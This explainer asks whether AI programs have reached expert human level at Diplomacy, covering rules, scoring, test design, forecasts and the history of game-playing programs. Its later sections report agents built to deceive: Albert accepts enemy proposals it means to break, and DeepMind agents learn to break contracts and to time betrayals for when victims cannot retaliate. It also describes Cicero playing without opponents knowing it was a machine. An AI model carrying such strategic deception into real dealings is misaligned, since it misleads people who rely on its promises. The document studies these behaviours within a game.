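# Have AI systems reached expert human level at Diplomacy?

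## How Diplomacy is played and scored

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, which Allan B. Calhamer designed in 1954 and first sold in 1959. Each player runs a European great power in the years before the First World War and tries to take over most of the continent. Chance plays no part once the players have drawn their countries. Before every move, the players talk, usually in private and in small groups, and then write secret orders that need not match what they promised. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) traces artificial intelligence research on the game back to the 1980s. The present dispute over whether a program has reached expert level is mainly about Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022.

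### The board and the year

The map has 75 regions of land and sea. Thirty-four of the land regions are supply centres, and a power may keep as many armies and fleets as it owns centres. Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey each start with three centres and three units, and Russia starts with four of each. The other twelve centres start out neutral. Powers usually capture these within the first few moves, and after that a power can gain centres only by taking them from another. All units are equally strong, and no region can hold more than one.

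A game year has two moves, spring and fall, and players negotiate before each. The sixth edition of the rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), allows 30 minutes of negotiation before the first move and 15 minutes before each later one. Players may say anything to anyone, and no agreement is binding, even if signed. Each player then writes one order for each of their units, and all seven players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can stay in place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water.

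A unit that loses its region must retreat or leave the board. Centres change hands only after the fall move, when each power takes any centre its units occupy. The power keeps that centre even if its unit leaves, until a rival's unit ends a fall there. In winter, powers with more centres than units build units at home, and powers with fewer centres than units remove some. Players may not talk during retreats or in winter.

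These rules are short, but they allow an enormous number of moves. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and a player must choose orders for all their units at once. Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions per turn at between 10^21 and 10^64, compared with fewer than 100 for a chess position.

### An attack on Burgundy

Since all units are equally strong, one unit cannot dislodge another by itself. If a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy, the two are evenly matched and neither moves. But if France has a second army in Gascony, which borders Burgundy, it can order that army to stay where it is and support the attack. France then has two units against one, and the German army has to retreat. If Germany anticipates this, it can order an army in Munich to support the one in Burgundy. The attack then fails, two against two, and would fail again next season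 if both sides repeated their orders.

France has no third unit within reach, but England has one in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, and a unit can support another player's move. If England orders Belgium to support the move from Marseilles to Burgundy, France attacks with three against two and takes Burgundy. England's order has to name the exact move that France makes. If the two players misunderstand each other and France instead sends the army from Gascony with Marseilles in support, England's order has no effect. Italy could also help France by attacking Munich from Tyrolia. Even if that attack fails, it cuts Munich's support, and France wins two against one.

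Now suppose England agrees to help but then orders its army from Belgium to Picardy. The attack on Burgundy fails, and the English army is now next to Paris and Brest, two of the three centres France began with. If France has no other units nearby, only the army in Gascony can get back in time, and it can defend only one of them. France has to guess which one England will attack. If it guesses wrong, it loses a centre and, unless it gains one elsewhere, a unit in the winter. Players call a surprise attack on an ally a stab.

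A lie can do damage without an attack. In one of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player promises to move an army out of Prussia and then leaves it there. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet into Berlin behind it, and neither can move.

Diplomacy is designed so that a player needs rivals' help to advance, and has to tell them enough about the plan for their orders to fit with it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as almost essential to victory, even though only one player can win.

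### How a game ends

A player who owns 18 of the 34 centres after a fall move wins outright, which is called a solo. The surviving players can also agree to a draw at any point, and experienced players often do, because they combine against whoever comes close to 18. Of the 156,468 human games in the dataset from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), 39.9% ended with a winner and 60.1% in a draw.

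Organisers may also limit a game's length by fixing a final year in advance. In the 2022 online games that Cicero played against people, play stopped at the end of 1908, after sixteen moves. When everybody knows the final year, a player can betray an ally in its fall turn without giving the ally a later turn to retaliate. The rules for the 2025 world championship, NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), avoid part of this problem because three of the four rounds have no time limit and only the tournament directors know when the fourth will stop.

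### Points for an unfinished game

A solo is easy to score, since the winner takes everything. Draws and games cut short need some rule for dividing the points, and players disagree about which rule is best. The oldest idea, draw-size scoring, gives every survivor an equal part. Most of the research on AI players uses the sum-of-squares score instead. If player *i* owns C_i centres at the end, that player's share is

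C_i² / (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²).

If a game stops with the seven players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares of their centre counts add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%. The table compares this with draw-size scoring and with the points the same position would have earned at the 2025 world championship. There the NADF gave each survivor 10 points per centre and an equal share of a further 60 points, and gave the leader a bonus of 2 points per centre.

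| Centres | Square | Sum-of-squares share | Draw-size share | World championship points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 42.0% | 16.7% | 130 |
| 8 | 64 | 26.9% | 16.7% | 90 |
| 6 | 36 | 15.1% | 16.7% | 70 |
| 5 | 25 | 10.5% | 16.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.8% | 16.7% | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7% | 16.7% | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 per year played |

The leader scores 25 times as much as the smallest survivor under sum-of-squares scoring, about four times as much under the world championship's system, and the same under draw-size scoring. An average score therefore means little unless the reader knows which scoring system was used.

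The system also changes how people play. If the leader in this example takes one centre from the runner-up, the leader's share rises from 42% to just under 50%. If the player on two centres loses one to the player on three, their share falls by little more than one percentage point. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a player on the forum of webDiplomacy, a site for online play, complained that the smallest powers have almost no reason to fight on, while the strong ones fight over centres that matter only for points. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on a Diplomacy blog, adds that a leader on 13 centres can score more than 50%, so two such games are worth more than one solo. Someone who plays well for sum-of-squares points may therefore be cautious about trying for 18 centres. The world championship rules instead encourage players to try for a solo, which earns 400 points compared with the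 130 in the table.

Under sum-of-squares scoring, the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so equally strong players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%, over many games. This equal share is the usual baseline for judging a program. A player who averages 28% has taken nearly twice the equal share and left the other six with an average of 12% each. A player's average also depends on the strength of the opponents, so a high average against weak opponents is easier to get than a modest one against strong opponents.

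Comparing players' average scores also assumes that each player gets a fair share of games with each country, because the seven starting positions are not equally good. In the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%. Austria-Hungary was defeated in 48.1% of games and France in 25.7%. Over a handful of games, the countries a player happens to be assigned can change their average substantially.

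### With and without conversation

Players call the talk in Diplomacy "press". The normal game, full-press Diplomacy, allows free private conversation. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players only submit orders. Both versions have the same board, units and legal moves.

Even in no-press play, players can communicate through their orders. A player who supports a neighbour's unit unasked is in effect offering an alliance, and Paquette and colleagues report that players propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Players cannot use these crude signals to explain a plan for next year, ask what Russia said to Turkey, or talk an angry neighbour out of a war. Restricted press, which researchers devised for programs, falls between no-press play and open negotiation. Players exchange proposals in a fixed code, such as an offer of peace or a pair of orders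 for the coming move.

Negotiation time varies even more than scoring. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Cicero, tested it in a "blitz" league where players had five minutes to negotiate before each move and could finish a game within two hours. That is fast even for online play. In the webDiplomacy forum discussion *Live game settings* (2020), an experienced member says five minutes is normal for live games without conversation, and seven or ten for games with it.

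The 2025 face-to-face world championship allowed 15 minutes of negotiation before each move through 1903, 12 minutes from 1904 to 1907, and 10 minutes from 1908 onwards. That adds up to almost three and a half hours over the sixteen moves to the end of 1908, compared with 80 minutes in blitz. Many online games have only one move a day, so the same sixteen moves take more than two weeks, and players have time to write at length and check what one neighbour tells them with another.

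Five minutes divided among six other players is 50 seconds each. Blitz favours people who read and type quickly, and it leaves little time to question a suspicious story. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that players negotiate in more detail in longer formats, which might be a harder test. Blitz results are therefore evidence about full-press Diplomacy in its quickest form.

### Terms from machine learning

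A few technical terms recur in the research on programs that play the game.

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes a position and gives a probability for each possible set of orders. For the French player in the Burgundy example, a policy might give 55% to covering Paris and 45% to covering Brest. The probabilities matter because all players move at once. If France always covered Paris, an English player who knew this would take Brest.

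A *value function* estimates the final score that a player can expect from a position. A program can use it to evaluate positions a move or two ahead instead of playing every line out to the end of the game. Gray and colleagues trained theirs to predict sum-of-squares scores, and a program that relies on such an estimate will favor moves that raise its expected sum-of-squares score, with all the side effects described above.

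An *imitation model* learns from records of human games to predict what a person would do in a given position. Bakhtin and colleagues call this *behavioural cloning*. The model can play by making the moves it predicts, and it picks up both human conventions and human mistakes.

In *self-play*, a program improves by playing against copies of itself and shifting its policy towards whatever scored well. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods are mathematically guaranteed, with enough computation, to reach a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that this guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. Seven copies of one program may settle on habits that suit each other but make no sense to a person. For example, a program might learn to treat a harmless fleet move as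 a declaration of war, and would then mistake any human who made that move for an enemy.

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. For instance, a researcher could test how much conversation contributes to a program's results by having it play one set of games with messages switched on and another with them off, then comparing its average scores.

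## What would count as expert level

"Human level" can mean anything from slightly better than the average person who joins an online game to as good as the best player alive. Bakhtin and colleagues used the phrase in the title of the Cicero paper and wrote of "strong human-level performance" in its discussion, but did not claim expert level there. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used "expert-level" in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* for another of Meta's programs, which plays without conversation.

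### Five different claims

The weakest claim is that a program does better than the average entrant. Under sum-of-squares scoring, that means averaging more than the equal share of 14.3% over many games. If the league admits beginners, an experienced club player would manage this easily.

Ranking in the top tenth of a league is stronger evidence of expertise, but how much stronger depends on which players the league counts. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Excluding people who played only once makes sense, because one lucky result can put someone at the top of the ranking. But Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) and the forum post *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* both dropped this qualifier and put Cicero in the top 10% of players. Even with the qualifier, a percentile doesn't show how far the league's best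 players are from the best in the world.

Players who regularly enter tournaments are a stronger group. To equal them, a program would have to do as well as they do against six opponents who all know the standard openings and join forces against a leader before that player can win. Equalling world champions is harder still, and a superhuman program would have to be better than all of them.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about the evidence needed to call a program superhuman. Generals.io is an online strategy game with a public ranking. The researchers called their program superhuman because it ranked first in all ten weekly standings published while it was playing, and under every rating they recomputed from 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players. Its rating was above every other player's margin of error, and it had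 a significantly better record than each of the two strongest humans. By comparison, Cicero's Diplomacy test consisted of 40 games.

A skill level also applies only to a particular version of the game. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* credits Meta's programs with superhuman play in a two-player version without conversation, and with human-level play in seven-player no-press games and in full-press blitz. People often confuse these results. The "bare facts" post said DeepMind had "solved" no-press Diplomacy in 2020, and a reader objected that DeepMind's paper did not even report human-level play.

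### One against one, and one among seven

In most board games, researchers can test the strongest claims directly by having their program play the champion. Stratego, for example, is a two-player wargame in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. They spread 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found.

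Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. If the games were independent, a player no stronger than Niemeijer would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer kept changing his approach, but being free to do so was an advantage to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship, so the result does not depend on one opponent's style.

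Nobody can arrange a one-on-one match in Diplomacy, which has seven players. In a two-player game such as Stratego, a match result has a clear meaning, and there is a standard of perfect play, an unbeatable policy that self-play can approach. That policy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Brown and colleagues point out that an equilibrium policy guarantees nothing in other kinds of games. In Diplomacy, six opponents can join forces against a player who follows such a policy and take everything that player has. How good a policy is therefore depends on who the other six players are and how they behave.

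Including a champion in the game doesn't solve the problem, because a program can finish ahead of the champion without outplaying them. If the program draws England and the champion draws Turkey, they start at opposite corners of the map and may not fight each other for years of game time. Austria and Russia could eliminate Turkey in the meantime. The other players also have a good reason to attack whomever they believe to be the strongest, so a famous player may start at a disadvantage.

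The nearest equivalent would be to have the program play many games against six champions and see whether it averages more than one seventh of the points. Suppose for simplicity that the winner takes all the points, and that the program wins one game in five where an equal player would win one in seven. It would take about 150 games for that gap to reach twice the standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck. Even in blitz, that is 300 hours of play for each champion. Scores vary less when players share the points, so fewer games would be needed, but probably still far more than the 20 that Niemeijer played.

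MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* quotes an October 2026 *Ars Technica* report that contrasts real negotiations with board games, which have "fixed rules and clear winners". Diplomacy falls in between, because its rules are fixed but many of its games end without a winner.

### The conditions of a test

Since no match can settle the question, the verdict on a program depends heavily on the conditions it plays under. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, written shortly after Meta's announcement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nearly all of Cicero's conditions suited a machine. Short turns hurry people, while a program can still send all six opponents long, detailed messages. People also tend to go quiet towards a neighbour they are about to attack, and experienced players take silence as a warning, which a program need not give. Mowshowitz did not expect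 Cicero, as it stood, to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

That prediction comes from someone who had played a single tournament game, and its reasoning was disputed. Mowshowitz counted the fixed end in 1908 as another advantage for Cicero, because people are slow to plan for it. One of Cicero's developers replied that the early stop had hurt the program because it handles endgames well. Settling the disagreement would require games with other end dates.

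The scoring system matters for the same reason. A program that has learned to protect a sum-of-squares lead might place poorly under the 2025 world championship rules, which favour players who try for a solo. The medium matters too. Cicero negotiates by private text message, with one player at a time. A program built for that has no practice with face-to-face tournaments, where people talk aloud, sometimes three or four together, and anyone can see who has gone off with whom.

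The most disputed condition is whether opponents know they face a machine. Brown and colleagues did not tell Cicero's opponents because they wanted to see whether it could pass as a person. They also expected that players who knew would try to identify it and then favour or shun it. In their earlier tests without conversation, several players said they had tried to find the program in order to attack it. Such targeting would make a program look weaker than it is.

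Secrecy can also make a program look stronger than it is. A player who is stabbed may spend the rest of the game on revenge, and fear of this deters attacks. Mowshowitz watched a recording of one person playing six copies of Cicero and concluded that the copies seldom took revenge. Strangers who thought Cicero was a person would still fear revenge, so it would be protected even if it rarely retaliated. Once opponents learned its habits, they could attack it at little risk. Tournament players face rivals who know their names and remember their past games, and Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos. To count as equal to such players, a program should have to face opponents who know what it is and have had time to learn how it plays.

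Another question is whether a program must show skill in negotiation separately from skill in moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) starts from the view that the best players master communication as well as tactics, and therefore examines Cicero's messages apart from its results. In human tournaments, however, the player with the most points wins, whether through negotiation or tactics. Good results against experts should therefore be enough to call a program an expert at Diplomacy, but not an expert negotiator, because a program with outstanding tactics could win with ordinary conversation.

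### Where the human experts play

Diplomacy has no single ranking that covers all its strong players. They are scattered over events that differ in pace and medium.

| Event or rating | Entrants | Negotiation | What a high place reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Diplomacy Championship, since 1988 | People who travel to the host city | Face to face, minutes per move | A few long games against a strong field |
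| Virtual Diplomacy Championship, since 2020 | Open | Live voice online | One weekend's play |
| Virtual Diplomacy League, since 2020 | Open | Live voice online | Results over a season, then one final game |
| Diplomacy Broadcast Network Invitational, since 2021 | Players with the best results of the previous year | Live voice online | Success against a selected field |
| Online Diplomacy Championship, since 2015 | Website users, mostly under pseudonyms | Written, one or two days per move | Patient written negotiation |
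| Website ratings | Every rated account | Varies by game | Long-run results, adjusted for opponents |

The world championship has the most prestige, but each edition is a small sample of play. Between 1988 and 2026, 27 people won its 34 titles, and no one won twice in a row. The results still reflect skill, since Cyrille Sevin and Andrew Goff have each won three times, and Sevin has finished in the top three six times. The 2025 champion, Noam Brown, had helped build Cicero. Winning one championship would show that a program belonged among these players, but not that it was the best player at the event.

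Some people succeed in more than one format. Nicolas Sahuguet won the world championship in 2006 and 2024 and the virtual championship in 2021. Steve Cooley shared the online title in 2017 and won the North American championship, which is played face to face, in 2019. So at least part of the skill carries over between speech and writing, and between fast and slow play. A person's title in one format is some evidence of strength in another, but this is less safe to assume for a program designed for a single format.

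Website ratings cover far more games than any tournament. A player's Elo rating rises when they do better than expected given their opponents' ratings, and falls when they do worse. Brown and colleagues used Elo to sort webDiplomacy players into five groups of roughly equal size, and had Cicero's language model imitate the top group. Roughly the top fifth of players on a public website will include many competent amateurs as well as the experts.

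Cicero's league matches none of the titles in the table. Its players negotiated in writing, as in the Online Diplomacy Championship, but in minutes instead of days.

### Forecasts of expert play

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that imagines AI progress year by year. In it, AIs can play Diplomacy "as well as human experts" by 2025. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo said he chose Diplomacy because he had expected developers to produce useful AI agents by training language models on games, and it seemed a game that a language model could learn. He now calls that route to agents "totally wrong", since developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

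Cicero appeared in November 2022, about three years ahead of the essay's scenario. In the comments under the essay, a reader quoted Meta's announcement and concluded that human-level play now seemed possible in regular Diplomacy. The reply was that things were moving "a bit faster than I expected", especially in Diplomacy. But Meta's announcement gave Cicero's percentile in a league, while the essay had specified expert level. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also treats beating humans as reaching expert level. It lists the date among the essay's misses because AI "first beat humans at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025".

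Kokotajlo has become more sceptical. He told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it was only as good as people who did not know they were playing an AI. As he remembered it, Meta kept the program anonymous for fear that players would talk it into giving everything away, but Brown and colleagues gave different reasons. His broader point may be right, but the league games cannot confirm it, because Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents about the program until the research was over.

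Forecasting sites have set both higher and lower bars. Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) opened four months before Meta presented Cicero and was still open three years after. In December 2024 its median forecast was 20 November 2025. The median had moved to 26 November 2026 by August 2025 and to 11 July 2027 by November 2025. Such forecasts naturally drift later as time passes without the event, but this one moved almost 20 months later in only 11 months.

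Manifold's *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players* sets a much lower bar. It resolves as "yes" if a model without special training in Diplomacy beats the human players' average score over 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028. Its author modelled the question on Cicero's result but added a note that an above-average score is enough, although Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average. Manifold users gave "yes" a 56% chance in April 2026. The criteria do not specify how strong the opponents must be, how long players have to negotiate or whether the opponents should know that one player is a machine, so a model could meet them by narrowly outscoring beginners in blitz games.

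## Contests between programs, from hand-written rules to neural networks

A test against champions might need 150 games and hundreds of hours. Programs don't need rest or prize money, so researchers can have them play each other far more often. Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each of the main comparisons in their study of negotiating programs. Most of the early evidence about Diplomacy programs comes from contests between programs, although the first serious negotiating program played against people.

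### Diplomat

According to a legend that the programmer Danny Loeb recorded, a program entered the first postal game of Diplomacy in 1963 and was eliminated in 1903, the game's third year. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem presented a far more ambitious program, Diplomat, in 1988. Kraus and Lehmann's *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* reports that it could make and answer proposals, and could either explain its goals to a possible ally or hide them. Three programmers worked on it for three years.

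Diplomat divided its work among separate processes, each handling one part of the game, such as negotiation or moves. It used a formal language with four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann (1989), in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*, explain how it dealt with suggestions, which could be vague or detailed. In one example, England suggests to France that they cooperate against Germany. Diplomat quickly estimated the value of vague offers like this one and kept talking if it found any chance of gain.

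In another example, Turkey proposes to Russia that they attack Serbia together and that the Russian army in Warsaw move to Galicia. Diplomat first filled in whatever such a message left out. It then searched for complete plans that fitted the suggestion, estimated what each side would gain, and compared the result with its other options. It could accept, refuse, send back a better plan or ask for more details. Its programmers also gave it adjustable settings for aggressiveness, loyalty and willingness to take risks, so that its behaviour would vary.

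Kraus and colleagues tested Diplomat over 100 seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced player. Many of the people in these games did not guess which power it was playing. But 100 seasons is only about six games of the length Cicero later played, and the researchers gave no scores and did not describe the opponents. They also reported that in 92% of 63 cases, Diplomat correctly predicted whether its ally meant to keep an agreement. A program that always predicted loyalty would be right as often if allies kept 92% of their agreements, and the researchers did not report how many they kept.

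A later paper on the program, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), repeats the claim that the program consistently played better than people. Kramár and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most programs before 2019 relied on hand-written rules and played far worse than humans, with or without communication.

### DAIDE and Albert

Such claims were hard to check by playing programs against each other, because each program needed a person to look after it during a game. In January 2002 a group of programmers began building a shared system, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE). In *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project*, Norman describes a central server that runs the game and passes messages between programs, which can connect over the internet.

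The messages consist of three-letter codes, and the language has levels. At level 0, programs only submit orders. Level 10 adds offers of peace and alliance, level 20 adds proposals for particular orders, and level 80 lets a program accuse another of breaking its word. Norman thought that the top level, 130, could express most of what players discuss in plain English, apart from the weather. Here is a level 20 message:

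PRP (XDO ((ITA AMY PIE) SUP (GER AMY BUR) MTO MAR))

In English, this means "I propose that the Italian army in Piedmont support the German army in Burgundy in its move to Marseilles." PRP marks a proposal, XDO an order for somebody to give, SUP a support and MTO a move. Under DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax*, the other program can reply YES to accept, REJ to reject or BWX to refuse to answer.

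Norman wrote one of the first DAIDE programs, DumbBot, in 15 hours. It gives each region a value and moves its units towards the most valuable ones. DumbBot once won a solo against three people in a small four-player variant, which may have been the first time a program beat an all-human field. Its opponents knew which power it was playing, and each apparently decided to defeat the other humans first and deal with DumbBot later. DumbBot won largely because they ignored it, so the result is little evidence of its strength.

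Jason van Hal's Albert was the strongest of the DAIDE programs. In an interview with Diplomacy World, Norman called a no-press game against six Alberts "very difficult". Albert estimates how likely each order is to succeed, and it builds up trust with other powers even when nobody can send messages. Van Hal's programming notes, *Coding Press* (2013), explain how it negotiates. If a power breaks a peace agreement, Albert treats this as an act of war and cancels all its other agreements with that power. But an alliance requires no particular action, so a partner can't break it by doing nothing. Albert answers allies and neutral powers truthfully, but it sometimes accepts a proposal from an enemy that it does not plan to honour. How often it does this depends partly on a deceptiveness setting, which it picks at random at the start of each game.

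Most DAIDE programs made little use of the language. Ribeiro, Mariano and Seabra Lopes (2009) noted in *DarkBlade* that few used even level 10 messages. Diplominator, one of those that did, performed slightly worse than DumbBot without negotiating and slightly better when it negotiated.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition tested the value of negotiation more directly in 2017 and 2018. Dave de Jonge and colleagues reported the results in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018). Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of a program, and an existing program, D-Brane, chose the moves. No entry did significantly better than D-Brane playing without negotiation. The organisers' own experiments indicated that coalitions do matter in Diplomacy, so the problem probably lay with the entries rather than the game.

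### DipNet learns from human games

In 2019 Paquette and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with DipNet, an imitation model trained on their collection of more than 150,000 human games. About two thirds of these were full-press games, so DipNet learned partly from moves that people had agreed on in messages that the records did not include. DipNet plays only no-press Diplomacy.

The network receives the current position and the orders from the last round of moves as a list of numbers for each region. Each of its first 16 layers combines every region's numbers with those of its neighbours, so information about a fleet in the North Sea gradually reaches regions farther away. A second network then chooses orders for one unit at a time, considering only legal orders. It takes into account the orders it has already chosen, so it can match a support with the attack it supports.

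DipNet predicted a human player's complete set of orders exactly in 23.5% of cases. This is high given how many sets are possible, and an exact match is a strict standard because players often have several reasonable choices.

Paquette and colleagues compared two programs by having one play a single country against six copies of the other. A single DipNet won 28.9% of 208 games against six Alberts, at least twice the rate expected of an equally strong player. A single Albert won 5.8% of 278 games against six DipNets and lost all its centres in 81.3%. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large, so DipNet was clearly the stronger program.

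Paquette and colleagues then tried to improve DipNet through self-play, with mixed results. The self-play version won 14.0% of its games against six copies of the original, while the original won 6.2% against six copies of the self-play version. But when the researchers filled each seat at random from a pool of programs, the two versions received similar ratings.

The self-play version also cooperated less effectively than the original DipNet. The researchers counted how often a unit's support for another player's unit was decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. This was true of 10.2% of such supports by the original and 5.3% by the self-play version. Among people, the figure was 7.7% in no-press games and 23.6% in full-press games. Conversation makes people's support about three times as likely to be decisive, and a program trained only on no-press play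 cannot gain that advantage.

### Best responses to sampled opponents

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found a better way to learn from self-play a year later. A "best response" is the policy that scores highest against a given set of opponents. Diplomacy has far too many possible orders for a program to calculate one exactly, so Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, approximated it by sampling:

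1. Train a policy and a value function on human games, much as for DipNet.
2. In each position, draw a limited number of candidate sets of orders for the player.
3. Draw a number of likely combinations of orders for the six opponents.
4. Work out the position that each candidate would lead to against each of these combinations, and use the value function to estimate the player's expected result.
5. Average the estimates for each candidate and play the one with the highest average.
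6. Play many games in this way, train new networks to predict the chosen orders and the results, and repeat from step 2.

If *c* is a candidate, b_1 to b_B are the sampled combinations of opponents' orders, and *v* is the estimated value of the resulting position, the average in step 5 is

Q(c) = [v(c, b_1) + v(c, b_2) + … + v(c, b_B)] / B.

In the Burgundy example, France has one army and must cover either Paris or Brest. If the English army goes to Paris in six of ten samples and the two centres are equally valuable, covering Paris scores higher on average. But if France always covers Paris, England's best response is to always attack Brest. France's best response to that is to cover Brest, and the two could keep switching without improving.

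One remedy, fictitious play, is to respond to all of the opponents' policies so far, not just the latest one. Anthony and colleagues tried two versions, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, alongside a simpler method, IBR, that responds only to the latest policy. FPPI-1 trains its network to imitate the average of all the best responses so far. FPPI-2 imitates only the newest best response, which it calculates against opponents drawn from earlier stages of training. The table shows one agent's average score against six copies of another, where an equal share is 14.3%. A win scored 1 point, and if a game was still going after about 80 game years, the survivors split the point equally.

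| Single agent | Against six DipNets | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six IBR | Against six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three new agents were much stronger than DipNet, which scored almost nothing against six copies of any of them. How the three ranked depended on their opponents. FPPI-1 did best of the three against six DipNets and worst against six FPPI-2 agents.

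That makes it risky to predict results against people from results against programs. Anthony and colleagues used DipNet as a stand-in for human players because it imitates them, but it lacks some of the abilities that make people difficult opponents. Its input covers only the current position and the last round of orders, so it cannot take into account that a neighbour stabbed it two game years earlier. It also does not learn an opponent's habits from one game to the next, as people do. Anthony and colleagues noted that human players could exploit earlier programs after only a few games.

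The researchers looked for similar weaknesses in their own agents, using the sampling method to calculate responses to a finished agent. The strongest of these exploiters averaged 48% against six copies of its target, more than three times an equal share. It had access to the target's own networks, which a human opponent would not have. When exploiters had much less information about the target, the agents became harder to exploit as training went on.

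These contests show fairly clearly that DipNet was stronger than Albert and that DeepMind's agents were stronger than DipNet, but they do not show how any of the programs compare with human players. Anthony and colleagues described Diplomacy programs as "far weaker than human players" even in games without conversation. They did not test their new agents against people, though the developers of later no-press programs did.

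### Agents that make and break agreements

Kramár and colleagues, also at DeepMind, gave agents trained with best-response methods two ways to make agreements about the coming move. Under the simpler one, two agents could agree to peace, which meant not attacking each other's units or entering each other's centres. Under the other, an agent could propose a contract that fixed every order for both sides. Each agent then chose one contract from those it had proposed or received, and a contract took effect only if both sides chose it.

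To find good contracts, the agents simulated the next move with and without each contract and estimated how much each side would gain. They looked for the contract with the highest product of the two gains, a rule from game theory called the Nash bargaining solution. If a contract raises each player's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, the product is 9. A contract that gives one player 7 points and the other 1 has a product of only 7, although its total gain is larger. The rule therefore favours contracts that the other side has a reason to accept.

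When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. With peace agreements alone, they won up to 56% more often. The entries in the 2017 and 2018 competitions had gained no such advantage from negotiating.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break contracts. The more sophisticated type chose its best orders on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement, even if those orders broke its own promise. These agents won two to three times as often as honest negotiators, which continued to act as if their partners would keep agreements.

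The researchers tried two defences. One kind of agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. Another, the sanctioning agent, also tried to harm the offender for the rest of the game, choosing orders that maximised its own chance of winning minus the offender's. Suppose one set of orders gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance and the offender 15%, and another gives them 18% and 5%. The agent chooses the second, giving up 2 percentage points to reduce the offender's chance by 10. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, habitual contract-breakers won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

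A final agent learned when to betray, keeping its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six sanctioning agents, the best version honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than its opponents. Kramár and colleagues point out that some human players follow the same strategy, keeping their word until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

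Honesty in these experiments depended on the threat of a long punishment. The learned betrayals came on average at turn 82 under one form of agreement and turn 93 under the other, in games that lasted more than 100 turns. A blitz game that stops after sixteen moves gives a victim much less time to retaliate. Sanctioning also hurt the agents that did it when many others broke their contracts. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents was not completely stable, because its members could gain by no longer punishing others or by cheating a little themselves.

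The agents could communicate only through contracts. An agent that broke a contract could not apologise, though DAIDE had a code for apologies, and its victim could not warn a third power or ask for help in taking revenge. Training had also made the agents' play less like the human games they first learned from, and Kramár and colleagues added nothing to keep it humanlike. The study gives strong evidence that agreements help these agents when they play one another, but no evidence about whether people would accept their offers or trust them after a betrayal.

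## Matches against people without conversation

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) began testing Diplomacy programs against people in 2020, starting with the no-press game. These tests are simpler to run because a program only has to submit orders and nobody can recognise it by its writing. Players still need allies but can find them only through their moves.

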